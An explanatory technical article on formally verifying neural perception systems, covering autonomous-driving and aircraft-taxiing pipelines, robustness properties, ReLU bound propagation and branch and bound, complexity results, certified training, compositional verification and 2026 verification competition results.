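# Verifying Neural Perception Systems: Limits of Scale, and the Gap Between Robust Components and Safe Systems

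## What is a perception stack, and what would it mean to verify one?

A perception stack is the hardware and software that turn a vehicle's sensor readings into an estimate of its surroundings, including which objects are near, where they are, how fast they are moving and where the road is clear. Self-driving cars, drones and some experimental aircraft have one. Neural networks do much of the interpretation. Planning and control software relies on the resulting estimate, so a vehicle will not brake for an obstacle missing from it. In the strict sense used in formal methods, verifying a perception stack means proving mathematically that it has a stated property, whereas testing only samples its behaviour. Researchers must first choose the property and the part of the stack it applies to.

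### From the lens to the brakes

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) treat a modular pipeline of sensing, perception, planning and control as standard. In their version, the perception module takes in camera images and passes a list of detected objects to the planner. Many steps lie between the images and the list. Autoware, an open-source driving stack, is convenient to study because its developers publish every interface. Its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the parts of version 2.0.0 in detail. The example here is a hypothetical camera frame from a car following a lane with a broken-down van some way ahead.

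Light passes through the lens and a colour filter, usually in the Bayer pattern, so that each element of the image sensor records only red, green or blue. An image signal processor then builds the picture. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data, describes a sequence in which the processor corrects defective pixels, fills in the two missing colours at each pixel (demosaicing), reduces noise, corrects colour, compresses the range of brightness (tone mapping) and finally sharpens the image. The result is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. Demosaicing can introduce artifacts, according to *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and sharpening deliberately amplifies fine detail, so a small disturbance in the light at the lens may not remain equally small in the pixels that reach the network.

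The next stage is the detector, a neural network that takes the finished image and outputs candidate boxes. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical entry with an index, the class "car", a probability of 0.9 and a bounding box. One van tends to produce several overlapping boxes, so non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. OpenMV's *Non-max suppression* gives the algorithm, which sorts the boxes by score, keeps the best, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats with what remains. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For Autoware's camera detector, TIER IV's *autoware tensorrt yolox* lists default thresholds of 0.7 for overlap and 0.35 for the score, so a van that scores 0.34 disappears from the list.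 Suppression is ordinary code that runs after the network, so a proof about the network alone does not cover it.

A flat box in a camera image gives the van's direction but not its distance. Lidar, a laser scanner, supplies the distance as a three-dimensional point cloud. Autoware removes the ground points and groups the rest into clusters. In its camera-lidar configurations, it then gives each cluster the class of the camera box it falls in. A separate network finds three-dimensional boxes directly in the point cloud, by default within a square that extends 76.8 m from the car in each direction. Radar adds objects farther away.

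All these detections go to a tracker, which accepts up to twelve streams. For each batch, it predicts where its existing tracks should now be, matches the new detections to them, updates the matched tracks, drops stale ones and starts new ones. This gives each object an identity and a velocity. The tracker publishes its estimates ten times a second, whether or not every detector has sent its output. It can keep estimating the van's position through a frame in which one detector missed it, so a detector error does not always become an error in the final estimate.

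A prediction step then adds each object's likely future paths to the list, which goes to the planner. Autoware's *Perception* specifies that each object's entry contains the probability that the object exists, its class, its position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties, its shape, and its predicted paths with a confidence for each. The planner also receives traffic-light states, a grid map that marks blind spots as unknown, and the lidar's obstacle points, which bypass the neural networks in the default setup. It outputs a trajectory, which Autoware's *Planning* describes as a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations. The controller converts the trajectory into a command to the vehicle, for which Autoware's *Control* lists a target steering angle, velocity and acceleration. The car's resulting motion changes where the camera takes its next frame.

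Autoware's *Perception component design* lists "error-free recognition" among its non-goals and leaves pursuing it to those who build on the platform.

Some recent stacks expose fewer of these interfaces. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the change to a weakness of modular designs: engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. An end-to-end system is trained on the final driving behaviour and learns the whole mapping from sensors to driving plan, though many such systems keep structured stages inside. Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo also trains its model end to end, and the model's components exchange learned embeddings, which are vectors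 of numbers without a fixed human meaning. But the company also keeps explicit objects and a separate onboard check of each trajectory, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The explicit objects are valuable for verification because an engineer can state how wrong a distance to a van may be, which nobody can yet do for an embedding.

### What a verifier proves

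White-box verification means proving a property of a neural network by analysing its weights and structure, whereas testing needs only its outputs. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a verification tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. The property consists of a condition on the network's inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet whenever the inputs satisfy the first. The tool can return "holds", "violated" with an input that breaks the property (a counterexample), or "unknown", or it can run out of time.

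The property that researchers prove most often is local robustness. Write $N$ for a network that gives each image $x$ one score per class, and $N_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$. The network is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad \arg\max_i N_i(x') = \arg\max_i N_i(x).$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value. On images with 256 brightness levels, a radius of 2/255 lets every value move up or down independently by as much as two levels. These changes are tiny to the eye, but they allow too many images to check one at a time. A colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels holds 216,000 values, and with five options for each value the set has more than $10^{150{,}000}$ members. A verifier instead computes a lower bound on the winning class's lead over every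 other class across the whole set. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. For a network that outputs a quantity such as a distance, the corresponding property is that $|N(x')-N(x)|$ stays within some tolerance $\delta$.

The formula compares the network's output with its own output at $x$, not with the correct answer, so a network that mistakes a van for open road can still be robust. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which they have also proved local robustness. This measure accounts for correctness, but only on images that someone has labelled.

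A certificate is a proof, exact or statistical, that a stated property holds for a stated set of inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a paper on training networks that are easier to certify, separates the deterministic certificates a verifier gives from the probabilistic ones that come from randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

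A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless, so most of the engineering effort goes into losing as little completeness as possible while keeping the verifier fast. Soundness matters more for safety, and the competition's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

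Even a sound verifier's proof applies only to a mathematical model of the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers analyse the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. They built networks whose behaviour depended on such details of the hardware and software, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. They sabotaged these networks deliberately, so the finding bears more on security than on everyday rounding.

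### A claim about the network and a claim about the aircraft

The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reduces an autonomous vehicle to four parts: a sensor, a perception network, a controller, and the dynamics (the physics of how the vehicle moves). Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Boeing developed an experimental system of this kind around a network named TaxiNet. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error (the sideways distance in metres from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). The controller uses these two estimates to steer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of TaxiNet that has 24 layers and takes colour images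 of 360 by 200 pixels, which makes it small compared with the networks in a car.

A component claim about TaxiNet might be that, for a given image and every image within $\varepsilon$ of it, the estimated cross-track error changes by less than half a metre. A system-level property is a requirement on the behaviour of the whole vehicle over time, such as Mitra and colleagues' requirement that the aircraft never leave the taxiway. This means that $|\mathrm{cte}| \le d$ at every moment, where cte is the true cross-track error and $d$ is a limit set by the width of the pavement. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a limit of 8 m and also required the heading error to stay within 35 degrees. They then computed the probability that the aircraft would eventually violate either requirement, because most systems that rely on a camera can't guarantee that it never will.

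The two claims differ in what they range over. The first concerns one image and its neighbours. The second concerns every path the aircraft might take, and each path depends on a closed loop: perception drives control, control moves the vehicle, and the movement changes what the sensors record next. Let $s_k$ be the true state at step $k$, $p$ the camera, $h$ the controller and $f$ the dynamics. In notation close to that of *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), the loop is

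$$z_k = p(s_k), \qquad y_k = N(z_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = f\big(s_k, h(y_k)\big).$$

Engineers know $h$, have the weights of $N$, and usually have a fair model of $f$, but nobody has a formula for $p$. The same position on the taxiway produces different images at noon and in rain, and a proof about the aircraft has to cover all such variations.

Neither claim implies the other. A network that output zero for every image would be locally robust at any radius, but the aircraft would drift off the pavement while its controller registered no error. Conversely, an estimate that jitters by a metre from frame to frame may do no harm if the aircraft is slow and the errors cancel. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran an early TaxiNet in a flight simulator and traced some of its failures to the aircraft's own shadow,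 which appears in the image on clear afternoons. The shadow changes a whole region of pixels by far more than two brightness levels, so the shadowed image lies outside a small radius around the shadowless one.

Research has divided along the same line. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying a vision network, notes that network verifiers treat the network in isolation, while a separate community in control engineering studies the safety of the whole loop. A perception contract would connect the two by stating a bound on how far the estimate may be from the truth that is tight enough to prove the vehicle safe.

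### A car that has to stop in 50 metres

The car approaches the broken-down van at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The brakes act 0.5 s after the van comes within reliable detection range, and the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m in that time. It then slows at a constant 5 m/s². The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m, so the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 m to stop.

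The car's camera takes 10 frames a second, so the car travels 2 m between frames, and five frames pass during the delay. If perception first detects the van at 60 m, the car stops 10 m short of it, which is the distance it travels in five frames. If detection comes at 40 m, only 30 m remain for braking after the delay, and the car hits the van at 10 m/s.

The system-level property here is that the car stops before it reaches the van, throughout the operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather, light and speeds for which the makers intend the system. A component claim of the kind that verifiers handle would be that, in the frame from 60 m away, no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel value makes the detector miss the van. Can anyone prove that for a network of the size that cars use? If someone did, would the car be safe? If not, what could engineers prove that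 does bear on whether the car stops in time?

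## How does a verifier prove something about a network, and why does the cost grow?

A verifier covers a whole set of inputs at once by computing with ranges. It starts with the range of each input, uses those ranges to bound the values each neuron can produce, and ends with an output range that contains every value the network can give. This range usually also includes values the network can't give. The proof is finished if the whole range satisfies the property. Otherwise, the verifier has to narrow the range, which takes most of the computation in verification.

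### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU to it. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

$$a = x_1+x_2,\qquad b = x_1-x_2,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b).$$

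Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 2.5. This is true, since the largest value $y$ reaches is 2, for example at $x_1=x_2=1$.

Interval propagation bounds $y$ with the least computation. The sums $a$ and $b$ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is valid but loose, because the method treats the two neurons as independent. They can't both output 2, since $a = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $b = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

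A linear relaxation keeps some of that connection by bounding each ReLU with a straight line instead of a number. Between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le z/2+1$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \;\le\; \left(\tfrac{a}{2}+1\right)+\left(\tfrac{b}{2}+1\right) \;=\; x_1+2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not exploit. But 3 is still above 2.5, so a verifier that stopped here would return "unknown".

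Branch and bound finishes the proof by cases. The difficulty comes from the bend in the ReLU at zero, and the bend disappears once the verifier fixes the sign of the sum going into the neuron. So the verifier splits the problem in two at some neuron, bounds each half, and splits again only where the bound is still too high. Suppose it starts with $a$. When $a<0$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the bound on $y$ falls to 2, so that half needs no more work. When $a\ge 0$, the first neuron outputs $a$ itself and only the second needs the line, which gives $y\le a+b/2+1=\tfrac32x_1+\tfrac12x_2+1\le 3$. That is no improvement, and the verifier has to split this half on the sign of $b$. The search ends with three leaves:

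| Signs fixed in the leaf | What $y$ equals there | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $a<0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ | 2 |
| $a\ge0,\ b\ge0$ | $a+b=2x_1$ | 2 |
| $a\ge0,\ b<0$ | $a=x_1+x_2$ | 2 |

Together the leaves cover every permitted input, so $y\le2.5$ holds.

The two neurons produced three leaves instead of four because one half closed after the first split. With $k$ undecided neurons, splitting on each one can double the number of cases, and in the worst case no case closes until the verifier has fixed all $k$ signs. The tree then has $2^k$ leaves, which is about a million for twenty neurons and about a trillion for forty.

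Only undecided neurons count towards $k$. If the first input lies between 0.6 and 1 and the second between −0.1 and 0.3, then $a$ is at least 0.5 and $b$ at least 0.3. Both neurons are stable, meaning that their sums keep the same sign over the whole input set, so $y$ is $2x_1$ and the verifier doesn't need to split. In a real network, a small radius around an image makes many neurons stable, which is one reason why verifiers do best with small radii.

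In a deeper network, loose bounds in one layer can create undecided neurons in the next. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.5-y)$. Since $y$ never exceeds 2, that neuron is always on. But a verifier that has only the bound $y\le3$ must allow for $2.5-y$ falling to −0.5, so it treats the neuron as undecided. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) write in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that verifiers that rely on relaxation alone fail more often as the network gets deeper or the radius larger, while verifiers that split take time exponential in the number of undecided neurons.

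### How working tools do the same thing

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treated the problem as one of satisfiability. Its tool extends a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The user gives the tool the opposite of the property to be proved. In the small example, it would search for an input with $y>2.5$, and if it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

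Reluplex reduces computation by postponing splits. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It adjusts the variables with the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear problems, and repairs neurons that violate the relation. It splits on a neuron's sign only after repairing that neuron five times.

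Katz and colleagues tried this on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. A solver that tried every sign pattern would face $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. In practice, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to fix the signs of the rest. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, with about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Computing time also rose quickly with the radius. At one test point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

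α,β-CROWN, which has been among the leading tools since 2021, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the main steps. The tool starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a line until it has a single linear formula in the inputs, whose extreme values are easy to compute. For upper bounds it uses the line from the example. For lower bounds, any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the tool can choose the slope. In the small network $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives only $y\ge x_1\ge-1$, whereas $\alpha=0$ gives the exact bound $y\ge0$. The tool searches for good slopes with gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that trains networks.

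The β in the name stands for the multipliers that bring a split's sign conditions into the bound. In the leaf where $a$ and $b$ are both non-negative, $y=2x_1$. Earlier bound-propagation methods couldn't use these two conditions, so over the original square they would have bounded $y$ below by −2. Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of each condition. Since $a$ and $b$ are non-negative in this leaf, $y\ge 2x_1-\beta_1a-\beta_2b$ for any non-negative multipliers, and choosing 1 for both makes the right-hand side exactly 0. A general linear-programming solver would find the same bound, but unlike this calculation, such solvers don't run well on graphics processors. On a common set of benchmarks, the method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. Ladner and colleagues list later additions to the tool, including cutting planes (extra linear constraints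 that tighten the relaxation) and, for smaller networks, a mixed-integer solver, which gives every undecided neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1.

Other tools carry a geometric set through the network. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, each with its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Linear layers map one zonotope exactly to another. At an undecided ReLU, the method adds a new segment to cover the error. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this amounts to bounding the ReLU between two parallel lines. For the small network, the lines are $z/2$ and $z/2+1$, giving $y$ a range of −1 to 3. A star set is more flexible because its coefficients can be subject to any linear constraints, not just the limits −1 and 1. It can therefore record the condition $a\ge0$ exactly, and a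 verifier can split one star into two at each undecided neuron. Repeating this for every undecided neuron gives the exact set of outputs, but the small network already needs four stars, one for each combination of signs. Branch and bound used only three cases because it needed a bound, not the exact set.

### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Better engineering has greatly extended the limits of verification since 2017, but complexity theory shows that no verifier can be fast on every network, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. The argument encodes a logical puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Nobody has found an algorithm that answers this quickly for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe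 none exists.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not q" becomes $1-q$. A single ReLU can then evaluate the clause:

$$c \;=\; 1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-p-(1-q)-r\big).$$

The value of $c$ is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if all three are false. The ReLU stops $c$ from rising above 1 when several parts are true. The network then adds up the outputs for all $n$ clauses. The sum reaches $n$ only if every clause is true, so a verifier that can decide whether the network ever outputs $n$ can solve the puzzle. Katz and colleagues used this construction to argue that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

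The proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must rule out an input of 0.5, which is neither true nor false. To do this, they required $\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and a small $\epsilon$, but the expression is 0 at $x=0.5$, so 0.5 passes. Requiring $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)=\tfrac12$ works, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it.

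Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, confirmed the theorem and strengthened it by showing that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), explains the flaws in the earlier proof and how to repair them. It also shows that the hard part is searching over the patterns of which neurons are on and which are off, as in the worked example. Once the pattern is known, the rest is a linear problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the whole verification problem takes polynomial time.

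More recent results show that verification remains hard in the worst case even when a network has few inputs or an approximate answer is enough. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that share the same on-off pattern. With $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and up to $n$ neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. The small network, counting its output as a layer, has $2^{(2-1)\cdot 2}=4$ regions. A verifier could check every region, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming 3-SAT requires exponential time. The number of inputs must appear in the exponent of the running time even when there is only one hidden layer. The paper also proves that even approximating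 the maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the difficulty of verification is not limited to networks with precisely aligned weights that a slight disturbance would make easy to verify. Noise does help the simplex method, which is slow on contrived problems but fast on average once random noise has shifted their numbers. In Soltanalian's model, an adversary chooses a network, and then random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, shifts every weight. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial time on average for every such network, randomized algorithms could solve all NP problems efficiently, which few researchers believe.

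Soltanalian's proof also starts from 3-SAT. It is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian turns a formula with $m$ clauses into a network whose maximum output is $(m-u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. The maximum outputs for the two kinds of formula therefore differ by at least $m/30$. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to $m$, but it is small enough that it almost never changes the answer.

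Verification becomes harder still if the weights are uncertain. When the weights are fixed, questions about the inputs of a network without ReLUs are linear problems, which are easy to solve. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that if the weights may vary within a tolerance, however tight, verifying even these networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP, and probably harder.

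All of these theorems concern worst-case networks. They rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, but they give no running time for a particular detector trained on road scenes. Soltanalian says this explicitly and lists features that could make a network tractable, such as a limited number of undecided neurons, a special architecture, or margins created by training. In the Reluplex experiments, for example, the tool needed vastly fewer than $2^{300}$ cases. But Sälzer and Lange point out that ordinary networks easily meet the structural conditions for their hardness proof, so the architecture alone can't show that a network avoids the worst case. In practice, the difficulty of verifying a trained network depends on how many neurons stay undecided over the input set of interest, and usually the only way to find out is to run a verifier.

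### The limit of relaxation

A tighter relaxation might avoid the computation that splitting requires, but Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that a large family of fast verifiers can only get so tight. Although these verifiers use different mathematics, they all relax each layer separately, and none can do better than the tightest relaxation of that kind. For a ReLU, that relaxation is a triangle, with the line from the worked example on top and the two pieces of the ReLU itself below. In the small network, no method that bounds each ReLU only from the range of its own sum can get the bound on $y$ below 3.

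They then measured how much the limit matters. Using more than 22 CPU-years of computation, they calculated the best possible bound of this type for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. For each image the relaxation gives a radius within which the network is provably robust, and an attack gives a radius at which it demonstrably fails. The attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times larger, and the optimal relaxation closed little of the gap that existing fast methods had left. Some of that gap could be the attack's fault, for missing nearby failures. But where an exact solver could supply the true answer, the optimal relaxation did not come much closer to it. Salman and colleagues called this the convex relaxation barrier. ("Convex" describes a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points, a property that makes optimization over the set efficient.)

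The barrier applies to one kind of relaxation, and researchers soon found ways past it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but bounds it as a function of all its inputs, not just their sum. In the small network, $x_1\le1$ and $x_2\ge-1$, so both $x_1+x_2$ and 0 are at most $1+x_2$, and therefore $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\le1+x_2$. Similarly, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)\le1-x_2$. Adding the two gives $y\le2$, the exact answer, without any splitting. Other methods relax several neurons jointly. In this example they could use $|a|+|b|\le2$, which also gives the exact bound.

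Such improvements also have a limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even a relaxation that treats all the neurons of a layer together, as tightly as convexity allows, gives inexact bounds for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. In its example, the first layer has two outputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The reachable pairs include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), which any convex set containing the first two must also contain. If the rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, its true minimum is 1, but the relaxation gives 0, the value at the unreachable midpoint. Relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not solve the problem.

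Mao and colleagues also found that a verifier can recover exact bounds by dividing the input set into suitable pieces, or by working on a version of the network rewritten with extra neurons that leave its function unchanged. Dividing the input set is a form of branching, so a tighter relaxation reduces the number of cases a verifier needs but in general cannot replace branching.

### Training a network to be provable

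The number of undecided neurons depends on the weights, so a developer can change the network instead of the verifier. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) suggested choosing smaller networks and accepting some loss of accuracy. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

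Certified training makes the bounds part of the training objective. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to give the correct class the highest score on each training image. Certified training first uses interval propagation or a linear relaxation to bound the scores over a whole neighbourhood of the image. It then adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the correct class's score above the upper bounds on the other classes' scores. The bounds are formulas in the weights, so the usual gradient methods work on them.

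How a network is trained can greatly affect how quickly it can be verified. Salman and colleagues cite experiments in which a mixed-integer solver was fast on networks trained against a linear relaxation but much slower on normally trained networks. They also cite a method that trained networks for fast verification and lost performance as a result.

The small network helps to explain the loss. Its interval bound of 4 is poor because the two neurons use $x_2$ with opposite signs and interval propagation misses the cancellation. The network $y'=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ has no such cancellation, so interval propagation gives its exact maximum of 2. But it computes a different function because it ignores $x_2$. At $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$, it outputs 0, while the original outputs 1. Training against loose bounds favours networks whose bounds happen to be tight, and those networks can represent fewer functions.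 Mao and colleagues recall an example of this limit, a theorem that no ReLU network computing the larger of two numbers has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation.

The same paper gives some reason to think that the sacrifice is partly avoidable. If the relaxation handles neurons jointly, then for every function that a ReLU network can compute, there is a network that computes it and that the relaxation bounds exactly. But the result does not show that training would find such a network. For now, developers give up accuracy for provability, and the amount varies with the dataset and the radius (the next section gives figures).

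### Cutting a network into parts

Verifiers often run out of memory on large networks before they run out of time. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) tested two leading verifiers on image classifiers of increasing depth, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Such classifiers are built from repeated blocks, and both verifiers handled up to nine blocks but ran out of memory beyond that. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has sixteen blocks.

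The tool CoVeNN cuts the network into consecutive parts and verifies one part at a time. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which comes from software verification. Let $A$ be the condition on the inputs, $G$ the property to prove, and $I$ a condition on the values that pass from the first part to the second. If the first part guarantees $I$ whenever $A$ holds, and the second guarantees $G$ whenever $I$ holds, then the whole network guarantees $G$ whenever $A$ holds. The condition $I$ applies to the values of hidden neurons, which have no physical meaning, whereas a contract between perception and control limits errors in metres or degrees.

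It is hard to find a condition loose enough for the first part to guarantee and tight enough for the second part to use. CoVeNN uses boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each value at the cut. It starts with the wide box given by bound propagation. If that box is too loose to prove the property, CoVeNN runs the first part on selected inputs to see which values occur, proposes a box between the observed one and the wide one, and uses an ordinary verifier to try to prove it. If the proof fails, the verifier's bounds show how far the box must widen to be valid. In an example with two values at the cut, the initial limits are ±5 and ±10, and the observed values stay within ±2 and ±4. The tool proposes ±3 and ±5 and then proves limits of ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to prove the property.

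Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. With an hour allowed per property, the better of the two ordinary verifiers proved 14 of the 140 properties and CoVeNN proved 95. Without refining the boxes, CoVeNN proved 45, so both the cutting and the refining helped. The deepest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons, but only about 700,000 weights. CoVeNN cut it into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties, while the ordinary verifiers proved none. Refinement made no difference on that network, so the improvement came entirely from the saving in memory.

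CoVeNN can't find counterexamples. It answers either "proved" or "unknown", and 42 of the 140 properties remained open for every tool in the study, so the results don't show which of those are false. Cutting a network also loses information that no refinement can recover. Suppose the small network is cut between its two ReLUs and the final addition. Each ReLU reaches 2 for some input, so the tightest valid box lets both values range from 0 to 2. The second part then has to allow for $2+2=4$, and the proof of $y\le2.5$ fails. The proof would work if the second part could use the fact that the two values never add up to more than 2, but a box can't express that condition. Mao and colleagues constructed an example where even arbitrary convex conditions lose information, because the convex set between the parts contains a point that the first part never produces.

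Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use the middle of a network in a different way, to verify similar images together. A developer usually wants results for a whole test set, and images of the same class tend to produce more similar values in the deeper layers. Their verifier, BaVerLy, analyses each image separately up to some layer, then analyses small batches of similar images jointly. If the joint proof fails, it removes the image that seems responsible and continues with the rest. On small image classifiers, this was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one, and at best 4.1 times. A speedup of that size cuts 13 hours to about 5, but three more undecided neurons can cancel it by multiplying the number of cases by up to eight.

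## How large a vision network can be certified in 2026?

The largest vision network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved every property posed for it. On two image classifiers with only about 70,000 parameters each, the same tool left 77 of 200 properties undecided. No single network size therefore marks the limit of verification, which depends more on how many input values may change, how far they may change, and how many neurons stay undecided as a result. Object detectors are the vision networks that matter most for a car, but those with proven properties are far smaller than the ones cars use.

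### What the tools proved

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 properties in the competition's main track and 245 in a second track. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the main-track properties, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It had also ranked first among the seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

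On small networks, progress has been dramatic. One ACAS Xu property occupied Reluplex for 110 hours without a complete result. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu properties, including that one, within a limit of 116 seconds each. But those networks have five inputs, whereas even a small image has thousands. On the main vision networks, α,β-CROWN's results were more mixed:

| Network | Parameters | Input | Proved | Refuted | Open |
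|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 224 × 224 pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 32 × 32 pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 64 × 64 pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 32 × 32 pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Cut-down YOLO detector | not stated | 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
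| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million values | 0 | 6 | 0 |

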